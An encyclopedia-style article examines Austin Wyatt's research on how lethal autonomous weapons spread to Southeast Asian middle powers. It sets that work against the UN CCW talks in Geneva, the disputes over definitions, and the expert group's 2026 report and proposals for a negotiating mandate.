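# Austin Wyatt on the UN autonomous weapons talks and the prospects for arms control

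## Austin Wyatt's work and how the Geneva talks operate

Austin Wyatt is an Australian security scholar who studies how autonomous weapon systems spread to states that are not great powers. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss what, if anything, to do about them. Wyatt judged that these talks were unlikely to produce a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that forbids the development, production and use of a weapon before armed forces field it widely. He proposed that states in the same region agree on voluntary guidelines in the meantime.

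### Wyatt's writing and career

Wyatt's research on the subject began in South Korea, where he worked on an undergraduate honours project and in 2016 took an internship at a university centre for field robotics. It grew into his doctoral thesis at the Australian Catholic University, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion* (2020). In it he asked how security in the Asia-Pacific would change once the middle powers of Southeast Asia adopted autonomous military technology. A middle power is a state below the great powers that still has influence in its region. Wyatt studied two, Indonesia and Singapore, because he thought other scholars had looked too exclusively at the United States and China.

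The thesis draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory that the cost of a military invention, and how much a military must reorganise to use it, largely determine which states adopt it. Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft are expensive and hard to copy, so few states have them. Wyatt expected autonomous weapons to spread faster because they draw on dual-use (civilian and military) technology such as machine-learning software, processors, datasets and mass-produced sensors. He placed the decisive change at the "demonstration point", a term he took from Horowitz for the moment when a new weapon's full military value first becomes clear and other states must respond. The argument matters for arms control because an agreement among the great powers cannot contain a weapon that smaller states can build or buy early.

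Wyatt turned the thesis into a book, *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* (2022), which Routledge published in November 2021. It keeps the thesis's structure almost chapter for chapter, including a late chapter that proposes a "soft" normative framework for Southeast Asia. Reviewing the book for Air University Press, Lieutenant Colonel Joshua Goldfarb of the US Air Force praised the two case studies but doubted that low cost would spread the technology as far as Wyatt supposed. Goldfarb wrote that the autonomous part may be cheap, but the long-range aircraft and ships that would carry it are not. A middle power might therefore acquire a gun that guards one site long before it acquires anything that alters the regional balance. This objection weakens Wyatt's claim about power more than his claim about spread, since a ban would have to cover the cheap gun too.

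Wyatt addressed the diplomacy directly in two shorter pieces in 2020. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, published in June with the US Air University, compares existing definitions and attributes much of the delay in Geneva to the lack of an agreed one. Wyatt gave the same view in plainer words the following month in a UNSW interview, *Ask an expert so just what is a killer robot* (2020). By then Wyatt was a research associate at UNSW Canberra, the university's campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

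He also wrote several works with Jai Galliott, a scholar of military technology who had sat on a review panel for the thesis. Their article *Closing the Capability Gap*, first published online in the journal *Asian Security* in 2018, contains an early version of the regional proposal. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the article presents the arrival of drones in Southeast Asia as a chance for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to lead in writing a framework suited to the region. For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Defence Force Academy in 2019 about how they perceived the technology. *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy* (2021) examines the options open to Australia, itself a middle power. The last two works concern armed forces more than treaties, but they show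 that Wyatt expects militaries to adopt these systems and wants them to do it safely.

Wyatt joined RAND Australia, the local arm of the American research organisation, in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Austin Wyatt* page. His subjects then changed. In *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption*, Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied what hinders the Australian military in bringing robotic systems into service. None of the other titles on RAND's *Austin Wyatt* publication list for 2024 to 2026 concerns the Geneva talks. They cover defence budgeting, cooperation on AI, cooperation between the United States and its allies on defence requirements, the use of AI in the electricity system, and AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. When Wyatt wrote to Goldfarb in March 2025 to update the book, the remarks Goldfarb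 reported were about generative AI, information warfare and loitering munitions (armed drones that circle until they find a target), not diplomacy.

RAND Australia addressed the diplomacy in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* quotes RAND Australia's view that the world remained "far from specific international humanitarian law prohibitions" on military AI, and attributes it to the organisation, not to Wyatt. Wyatt's own published assessment of the talks dates from about 2018 to 2022, before the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023.

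### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Scholars and governments most often cite the definition in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Alexander Kmentt, who directs disarmament policy at Austria's foreign ministry, uses almost the same words but notes that states have not agreed on a definition. The official title of the Geneva talks adds the word "lethal", so many documents use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

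Wyatt breaks autonomy down into a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking a target. A human operator controls these functions remotely in a familiar armed drone, so the drone is uncrewed but not autonomous. A landmine explodes with nobody in control, but it only reacts to a stimulus, so Wyatt classes it as automated. An autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to identify what is in front of it and carries out the sequence through to the attack.

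His standard example is the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DoDaam, with a camera and a heavy machine gun in a fixed housing. The thesis opens with one on a stretch of the border between the two Koreas that conscripts used to patrol. Wyatt describes it as among the first weapons able to select, identify and engage human targets with effective independence. It can tell uniforms apart and gives a warning before it fires, which is meant to lower the risk to civilians.

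Yet Wyatt also wrote in 2020 that no state had publicly acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon, and he insisted on distinguishing truly autonomous weapons from those that are only "highly automated". The sentry gun is close to the boundary between the two. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* guide describes autonomy as a function that many weapons can have to different extents, and one that may depend as much on how people use a weapon as on what the weapon is. The same gun could wait for an operator's approval one day and fire without it the next. An inspector who examined only the hardware might see no difference, and a treaty that bans a category of object would be hard to apply to weapons whose autonomy may depend on how they are used.

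### How the Convention works

The CCW deals with conventional weapons that, in the words of its full title, "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The convention itself, which states adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty that sets the terms on which states join, meet and make changes, but bans no weapon. The rules on weapons are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others. When a new weapon causes concern, the parties can add a protocol without changing the rest of the treaty. They did this in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before armies had fielded them widely, so there is a precedent for a pre-emptive ban. But blinding lasers are a much narrower category than autonomy, which has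 civilian uses and can be part of almost any weapon.

Only states that have joined the treaty, called High Contracting Parties, can participate fully. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* puts their number at 128 in 2025, compared with the UN's 193 members. The gaps matter especially for Wyatt's region. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, told officials at a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum that includes outside powers, that membership was still lacking in the region. States outside the treaty can attend as observers. Thailand did so in September 2025 and, as RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, reported, made no active interventions but joined other states in calling for negotiations. States that have joined the treaty do not always attend. Wyatt counted only three of ASEAN's ten members at the August 2019 session.

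The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. This applies at every stage: the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons must agree on its report, the parties must then agree to open negotiations, and the negotiators must agree on the text of a protocol. A single state can stop the process at any of these points without facing a vote it would lose. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that 70 parties supported a move to negotiations by September 2026. That was a majority of the membership, but a majority cannot open negotiations under consensus.

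The rule also applies to procedure. When a session in May 2023 ran out of official time and continued informally, Russia asked that campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) leave the room. According to Stop Killer Robots, many states opposed the request, but the observers still had to leave.

Diplomats disagree about whether this is a defect. States that are developing autonomous weapons, and many of their allies, defend the CCW as the only suitable place for the talks because the major military powers belong to it, and rules that those powers ignore would achieve little. Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that waiting for universal agreement "effectively guarantees standstill". He adds that a few states favoured the CCW in 2016 because they knew they could use its working methods to block progress. Kmentt is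 a party to the dispute, since Austria has led the effort to bring the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. On both sides' accounts, consensus keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks but gives each of them a veto.

### The Campaign and the talks up to 2019

Pressure for a ban first came from outside government. In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in AI, and they agreed to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, recalls in *Passing the Baton* that it originally aimed to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively and to establish the principle of human control over the use of force. By early 2021 the Campaign had 172 member organisations in 62 countries, including Article 36 and the International Committee for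 Robot Arms Control. Wyatt mistakenly lists the ICRC as a member too, but it takes its positions independently, though it works closely on the subject.

Wyatt regards "killer robot" as a deliberately unflattering term that keeps attention on killing and away from the many other military uses of autonomy. The term was effective at getting attention. Wareham writes that commentators mocked the name and called the goal unrealistic, while officials and serving officers asked why the Campaign had not started sooner.

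Autonomous weapons formally reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them to the Human Rights Council. The CCW parties then held informal meetings of experts in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The meetings had no power to negotiate, but governments, lawyers and engineers used them to explore what autonomy in a weapon might mean and whether existing law was adequate. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. Its drafters assumed that a person would make those judgements.

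At the end of 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body in which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. Wyatt notes that a meeting planned for 2017 did not take place, ostensibly for lack of money. A session was held that November, and The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), written that week, reported that Britain and Australia were resisting a ban as premature because nobody had agreed what it would cover. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), reports that the session ended without a common definition.

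The GGE met twice in 2018 and twice in 2019. Its main product was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW parties adopted in 2019. They include the principles that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that this accountability runs through a weapon's whole life cycle. The principles are not legally binding, and they do not define autonomous weapons or prohibit any. They probably passed because states that wanted a treaty could read them as a foundation for one, while states that did not could accept them as largely a restatement of obligations they already acknowledged.

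### Wyatt's position

With this record in front of him, Wyatt wrote in June 2020 that the talks were approaching their seventh year without an agreed standard for measuring autonomy, while the technology had not slowed to match. He concluded that a pre-emptive ban was unlikely. He also thought it the wrong aim, telling UNSW that fear should not justify banning "an inherently dual-use technology" at the expense of technically grounded debate. Of these two views, only the forecast can be checked against events. At the book's launch in 2021 he told UNSW that, in the absence of a ban, states should still develop common technical and doctrinal standards, so that early users would be less likely to attack the wrong target or escalate a crisis by accident. He thought regional organisations could go first if the UN could not do this, beginning with a definition that a few middle powers shared. He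 drew on three kinds of evidence: the competing definitions that states and campaigners had put forward, what states were saying and buying, and the voluntary guidelines that Southeast Asian defence ministers had already agreed for encounters between their aircraft and ships.

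## What competing definitions show about the chances of a ban

In his June 2020 article, Wyatt compared definitions that he chose mainly for their prominence. He considered how often scholars cited them, whether official statements after GGE meetings referred to them, and how much their authors had contributed to research on these weapons or on how military inventions spread. The government definitions that met these criteria came from the United States, Britain and China. He therefore compared none from Southeast Asia, although he ended by hoping that regional middle powers would agree on one.

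### Four definitions

Most later definitions start from the 2012 US directive and its test of whether a weapon can "select and engage targets" by itself. Wyatt quotes only that part. Conn (2016) shows in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that the passage goes on to include weapons that a human supervises and can override. The political scientist Heather Roff objected that "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. A bill in the US Congress uses "or" instead of "and", covering weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, so it would include a weapon that finds its own targets but needs a person to fire it.

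Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in 2011. Its doctrine described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions may be unpredictable. Wyatt objects that this comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence, and that no state would want a weapon it could not predict. A government that used this definition could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it was building.

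In April 2018, China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly endorse a ban. It listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant: they carry a sufficient payload and are meant to kill; they operate without human intervention during the entire task; they cannot be stopped once they start; they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets; and they learn from their surroundings until their abilities exceed human expectations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots first took the announcement as a victory. Wyatt says in one place that China supported a ban on use, and in another that it supported a ban on development and use. The first version is correct, and under such a ban China could continue developing the weapons.

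To represent the Campaign's view, Wyatt used a definition by one of its members, Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. It describes killer robots as weapons that "operate without meaningful human control", so the weapon itself can decide where and how to act, against whom, and with what effects. Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep real control over the use of force, though it has no agreed definition.

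### Three weapons under two definitions

Wyatt's examples show how much the American and Chinese texts differ. The Super aEgis II is the South Korean sentry gun described earlier. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles, supervised by an operator who can override it. The "Skunkcopter" is a drone with less-than-lethal munitions.

| Weapon | Does the US definition of 2012 apply? | Do China's five characteristics of 2018 apply? |
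|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II | Yes. It can select and engage targets by itself. | No. It can tell uniforms apart and gives a warning, so it does not attack regardless of target. |
| Phalanx | Yes. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises. | No. Its operator can stop it, and its main targets are munitions. |
| Drone with less-than-lethal munitions | Only if it selects its own targets. An operator flies the Skunkcopter remotely. | No. It is not meant to kill. |

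None of the three has all the characteristics in China's definition. Perhaps no weapon does, since an army has little use for one that it cannot switch off and that attacks regardless of target. Wyatt adds that international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim discriminately. China could therefore support a ban based on its definition with almost no effect on its own programmes.

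Wyatt's own proposal would classify weapons as semi-autonomous, supervised or fully autonomous, according to how much independent control they have over their critical functions. For the last group he borrows a working definition from his 2018 article with Galliott: a "weapon delivery platform" that can analyse its environment independently and make "an active decision whether to fire" with no human supervising or guiding it. He offers this as an early example. The definition also has gaps. It excludes the Phalanx because a person supervises it, and it seems to exclude loitering munitions because Wyatt wants to define autonomy at the level of the platform and not of disposable munitions. Those armed drones have since become one of the main uses of autonomy on the battlefield.

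In an interview with UNSW a month later, Wyatt gave a different definition as the one he used in his research. It matches Reaching Critical Will's text word for word, including the reference to meaningful human control that he had just criticised as vague. An attribution may simply have been left out of the interview. Even so, he appeared in print with two different definitions within weeks, while he was asking governments for a single stable one.

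### The case against a pre-emptive ban

The steps of Wyatt's argument are clear from the article and the interview, though he does not set them out formally. A ban without an agreed definition would be vulnerable from the start, and states have a political and strategic incentive to prefer definitions that exclude their own weapons. Autonomy is a matter of degree, so no natural line separates the weapons a treaty would forbid from those it would allow. The underlying technology is also dual-use, and many of its developers are outside the military. He concludes that states should stop arguing about a ban and work on measurable technical standards.

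The claim that a ban needs a prior definition is the weakest of these. Wyatt warns that autonomous weapons, like terrorism, could remain without a universal definition. Yet governments have concluded treaties against particular acts, such as hijacking, hostage-taking and terrorist bombings, without agreeing on what terrorism is. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is similarly narrow. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies use rangefinders and other lasers that might blind someone by accident. Its drafters did not have to define laser weapons in general. They also did not prohibit development or production, so the protocol falls short of the pre-emptive ban that the Campaign wanted.

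Britain's and China's definitions support the claim about incentives. The American definition is a partial exception because it covers a gun on US Navy ships. But the directive regulates only the Pentagon's conduct and allows waivers, so the United States gave up little by adopting a broad definition. States have the most reason to narrow a definition when a prohibition depends on it.

Autonomy comes in degrees, but this proves less than Wyatt suggests, because a treaty can set a threshold on a continuous scale. States have already made a legal rule that requires commanders to judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, which is also a matter of degree. The harder problem is that an inspector may be unable to see which side of the threshold a weapon is on, as with the sentry gun.

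The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 weakens the dual-use objection because it bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients according to what people intend to do with them. Manufacturers can lawfully use an ingredient of mustard gas in ink, for example. Governments could similarly prohibit a kind of weapon without prohibiting the image-recognition software inside it. Wyatt concedes that military use demands far more robustness, and more resistance to interference, than civilian designs generally have, so a treaty could address the distinctly military stage of development. Such a treaty would be harder to enforce than the chemical ban, because inspectors can sample chemicals and count munitions, but copied software leaves little to count. The chemical ban was also not pre-emptive, since it came after decades of use and many thousands of deaths.

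*Campaigner's Kit* (Hunt, 2019), the Campaign's handbook, includes essays that cite the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after it had failed to stop the harm. In both cases, governments could see the victims. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) notes that early calls for a ban on autonomous weapons relied on predictions about technology. The lack of public outrage may explain why governments responded without urgency. That is a better reason than the dual-use argument to doubt the chances of a pre-emptive ban.

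Some of Wyatt's figures were out of date when he published them. He took his count of only 19 countries supporting a ban from a Campaign list dated October 2017. Hunt gives the number as 28 in March 2019, over a year before Wyatt's article appeared. Wyatt's list of seven states believed to be developing such weapons cites a Red Cross paper from April 2016. Neither error overturns his forecast, since 28 was still a small minority, but support for a ban was growing faster than his figure suggested. He also suggests that scholars, regional bodies and non-governmental groups organised most of the discussion after the cancelled meeting of 2017, but he overlooks the GGE's sessions in 2018 and 2019.

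### The Campaign's reply and the two-tier approach

Wyatt objects to more than the Campaign's use of the name "killer robot". He argues that emphasising lethality distracts from systems that can contribute to death or injury without firing on anyone, such as cyber weapons, robotic supply vehicles and software that advises commanders. He thinks "full" autonomy is the wrong target, because people and machines share the work in most real systems. He also notes that Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, thought a police weapon would be under meaningful human control if a person had authorised the specific target and use of force, even if the weapon fired later. Others would disagree, and the phrase "meaningful human control" alone does not settle which view is right.

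He also recalls that a US warship shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988 even though people were controlling the ship's semi-autonomous system. Wyatt infers that human control must come with verification procedures and thorough training, or supervisors may trust the machine too much. This is his most useful criticism because it addresses what the human in control must be able to do.

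The Campaign had partly answered Wyatt before he wrote. In Hunt's handbook, the roboticist Noel Sharkey notes that police and border agencies use uncrewed systems for surveillance, and warns that some companies are arming them with Tasers and pepper spray, so the Campaign's concern was not limited to lethal weapons. Sharkey also offers guidelines for judging whether control is meaningful, drawn from 30 years of research on how people supervise machinery. The test is whether the people in charge can assess a target's significance, the need to attack it and the likely incidental effects. He warns that someone under stress, or with only moments to decide, easily falls back on automatic reasoning, which is close to Wyatt's own worry about the airliner.

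Hunt's handbook also names the ICRC separately from the coalitions of non-governmental organisations, which confirms that Wyatt was wrong to list it as a member of the Campaign. His mistake makes the agreement between the ICRC and the Campaign look like members of one coalition keeping to a shared position.

In *Stepping back from the brink*, the German political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) proposes a way to avoid the search for a definition. He argues for regulating autonomy in weapon systems through a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The rule would apply to what a weapon does and how people use it, whatever it is called. Sauer does not think this would be easy, because it requires new diplomatic language and armed forces are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy. His approach also shifts some of the difficulty from defining the weapon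 to defining human control, which Wyatt found the Campaign was vague about.

The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has moved in the same direction. In 2019 it still sought a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) instead calls for a two-tier treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest through rules on meaningful human control.

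The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes outlawing autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. Under these rules, a Super aEgis II that fired on people by itself would be illegal, but the Phalanx could still shoot down missiles.

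The two-tier approach partly weakens Wyatt's argument. When the only proposal is a ban, states would have to give up every weapon the definition covers, so they try to keep it narrow. They have less to lose from a broad definition if most of the weapons it covers face only conditions on their use. They still have to agree on which weapons belong in the prohibited tier.

### What the expert group agreed in 2026

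According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the CCW parties told the GGE in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This meant the parties did not have to decide first whether the result would be a treaty. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft.

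The GGE on LAWS's December *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set its target parameters, or if someone uses it without killing anyone. The draft has a two-tier structure. It prohibits weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, and those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Users must be able to deactivate the weapon in time or rely on a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. These measures are far more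 concrete than the phrase "meaningful human control" was when Wyatt criticised it.

Delegates still disagreed on two points of definition at the last session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Panama replied that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects their property, so there is no legal basis for drawing the line at lethality. Delegates also argued about "fire-and-forget" weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target the operator chose before launch. Ireland accepted that the text might exclude these but feared a loophole, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels and searches.

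The chair explained in a statement for the record, which appears in another United Nations transcript, that the exclusion applies to a group of targets that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The text would therefore cover a drone ordered to attack any tank it finds in a valley, but not a missile sent against one tank column that an officer has identified.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the final wording, which requires that the combination be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair explained that capability is decisive and that the group had declined to base the test on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. This is the opposite of the choice made in the blinding-laser protocol. Under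 this test, the sentry gun counts even when its operators choose to approve each shot. The Phalanx probably counts too, since it could kill people although its main targets are missiles. A drone that could not kill anyone would not count. The result is much closer to the American definition of 2012 than to China's list, yet China joined the consensus and welcomed the report.

The dispute over definitions may not be settled. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as defining the weapons, but the chair called it only a working characterisation, and it leaves room for later changes. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, calls the text a mixed success. The final version replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together". The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but Sari thinks the new phrase may take in sensors and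 computers in a wider network simply because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon. By contrast, the draft examined by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, would not cover AI systems that only advise people on targets, which is one of the gaps Wyatt had pointed out in the Campaign's approach.

The agreement also required concessions. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability and reliability of the weapons. In late August, the ICRC had called the predictability requirement essential. It had also asked for prohibitions beyond existing law, including one on weapons that target people, but the agreement does not include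 them. The prohibited tier therefore consists largely of weapons that were already illegal to use.

Wyatt predicted that states' definitions would continue to differ "at least while the debate remains focused on the question of a ban". The GGE's record supports that condition, since states that had disagreed for a decade accepted common wording in under three years once the group's mandate set the question of a ban aside. The record gives less support to his proposal that states agree on a definition before writing rules. Ireland told the final session that seeking a watertight definition before negotiations was futile, and the group settled for an imperfect one. Türkiye accepted the same wording but stated for the record that it created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Because Türkiye objected to new legal limits, a better definition would not have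 removed its objection.

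## What states have said, voted for and bought

In September 2026, Türkiye objected to new legal limits regardless of how the text defined the weapons. Wyatt's second kind of evidence concerns the interests behind positions like this, including what governments hope to gain from autonomous weapons and what they would give up. He looked for this evidence in Southeast Asia.

### The states missing from the debate

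In his thesis, Wyatt complained that discussion of autonomous weapons had advanced since 2015 but still centred on great powers and international law. He called this gap "particularly damning" for Southeast Asia, which has major trade routes and several places where a war could start. Some leading scholars had dismissed the effect of uncrewed weapons there because ASEAN's militaries lack the data networks the United States uses to run its drones. Wyatt replied that these militaries do not have to copy the American model and can instead buy a derivative weapon or adapt the underlying technology.

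Wyatt's evidence on participation comes from 2019. He noted that only three ASEAN members attended the GGE's August session, and that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had opened its Southeast Asian branch just a month earlier. He found that by September no ASEAN member had published its own position on the merits of a ban. The nearest equivalent was a short 2018 statement favouring regulation from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries that includes all of ASEAN's members.

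This is weak evidence for such a broad charge. Attendance at one session is a poor guide to a government's views, especially in a region where some states had not joined the CCW. A small foreign ministry may skip a technical meeting because it has nobody to send. A government that had already spoken through the Non-Aligned Movement's statement may also have seen no need to speak alone. Wyatt did establish that these governments had said little, and he looked to their armed forces for evidence of what they wanted.

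### Indonesia and Singapore

The thesis compares Indonesia and Singapore on five variables, which Wyatt adapted largely from Horowitz's theory:

- **Security threats:** whether the state faces dangers that the new weapon would help it meet.
- **Resources:** what the state can afford, what its own arms industry can build and what foreign suppliers will sell it.
- **Organisational capital:** how readily the armed forces change. This depends on how narrowly they define their main task, how much they invest in experiments and how old their institutions are.
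- **Domestic reception:** whether the public or the military has an aversion to the weapon, as many societies have to nuclear arms.
- **Operational practice:** whether the forces can devise, or copy, a way of fighting that makes good use of the weapon.

The last variable matters because buying a weapon early does not guarantee an advantage. In the late nineteenth century the French navy was first with several major inventions, including the submarine, yet Britain remained the leading naval power.

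Wyatt used only public material, such as defence research, government documents, think-tank reports and academic studies. He concluded that Indonesia and Singapore were taking "active and overt steps" to bring remotely operated and increasingly autonomous weapons into their forces. Indonesia, for example, bought armed CH-4 drones from China, and Singapore's navy has used uncrewed Protector patrol boats since the 2000s. Wyatt treats such remotely operated systems as precursors to autonomous weapons because military planners tend to judge a new weapon by their experience with a similar earlier one.

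Wyatt expected Southeast Asian militaries to let others adopt autonomous weapons first and to follow once the technology had matured and the barriers had fallen. He expected organisational problems to hold them back more than a lack of money. For each country he weighed five responses to a demonstration point: adopting the weapons on a limited scale, countering them with a different innovation, balancing against the states that had them, siding with a stronger power, or reasserting neutrality. He judged Singapore better placed than Indonesia for limited adoption.

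Neither country has an obvious reason to support a ban. Both depend on China economically and on the United States for security, and want to avoid choosing between the two. Wyatt compares their position to that of Melos, the small island that Athens ordered to submit during the Peloponnesian War. He argues that small states had to accept a great power's direction in earlier military revolutions because they could not obtain the decisive weapons, but that cheap autonomous weapons might give them more independence. He imagines a small state sending a swarm of inexpensive aircraft to cripple a rival's air force as its planes take off.

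ASEAN's members have old rivalries and can buy the same swarms as their neighbours, so each would have to prepare for a sudden attack by weapons that are hard to count. Armed groups and criminal networks also operate across the region. A government in this position could reasonably want both the weapons and rules that make an accidental clash less likely. This would explain why Indonesia and Singapore could modernise their forces while saying little about a ban. It also explains the appeal of voluntary rules, which would let them keep everything they had bought.

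Wyatt's case studies have limits that matter for arms control. They cover only two countries, which cannot represent ASEAN, and he did not interview the officials who decide what to buy or how to vote. His subject was also partly hypothetical, since he thought reliable, fully autonomous lethal weapons were not yet technically possible. He left Russia out of the detailed analysis because it had a smaller role in the region than China or the United States. That was sensible in a study of Southeast Asian security, but Russia would do more than any other state to shape the outcome in Geneva.

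His theory also assumes that states mainly seek power and security. It can explain why middle powers would buy a weapon, but it is less able to explain why several of them spent years after 2021 trying to outlaw it.

### Growing support for a treaty

The GGE's instructions changed slowly. In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a UN document (2022). The group could use the existing protocols as an example, but it did not have to produce a new one. In 2023 the parties asked more specifically for the elements of an instrument. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes this as the group's first three-year mandate. The parties preferred the group to finish before the end of 2025, according to the same document, but it took until September 2026.

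Support for negotiations grew while the experts worked. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the chair's draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted over 70 supporters.

The majority was much larger in the General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, but that text mainly asked for a report.

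These figures do not all measure support for a treaty. The 163 governments voted for negotiations on "an instrument", which could also be a voluntary document. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a narrower count from the midpoint of the Review Conference in November. Campaigners also cite a worldwide total of about 130. That total is probably higher because it can include countries outside the CCW and those that declared their support elsewhere, while the CCW has only 128 members, some of which do not attend or speak. The figure of 98 is the more useful guide to opinion at the conference. It is about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, although a few of the 98 may be observers.

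Wyatt did not foresee that a majority of states would support binding rules, but most of those states now want a two-tier treaty rather than the outright ban whose supporters he counted in 2020.

### Three proposals for a mandate

The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide what the GGE would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their proposal left the negotiators to decide which weapons to prohibit, building on the elements that the GGE had agreed in September.

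Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, proposed a slower version. It also aimed for a protocol but allowed until 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year.

The United States did not want a protocol. The fullest account of its position is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that drew on the conference documents. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

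Ratification takes time, so the argument about speed has some force. The American timetable weakens it, because a government worried that law cannot keep pace with technology would not normally ask for three years to draft a voluntary text. That timetable was the slowest proposed, with a first version due only at the end of 2029.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
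|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
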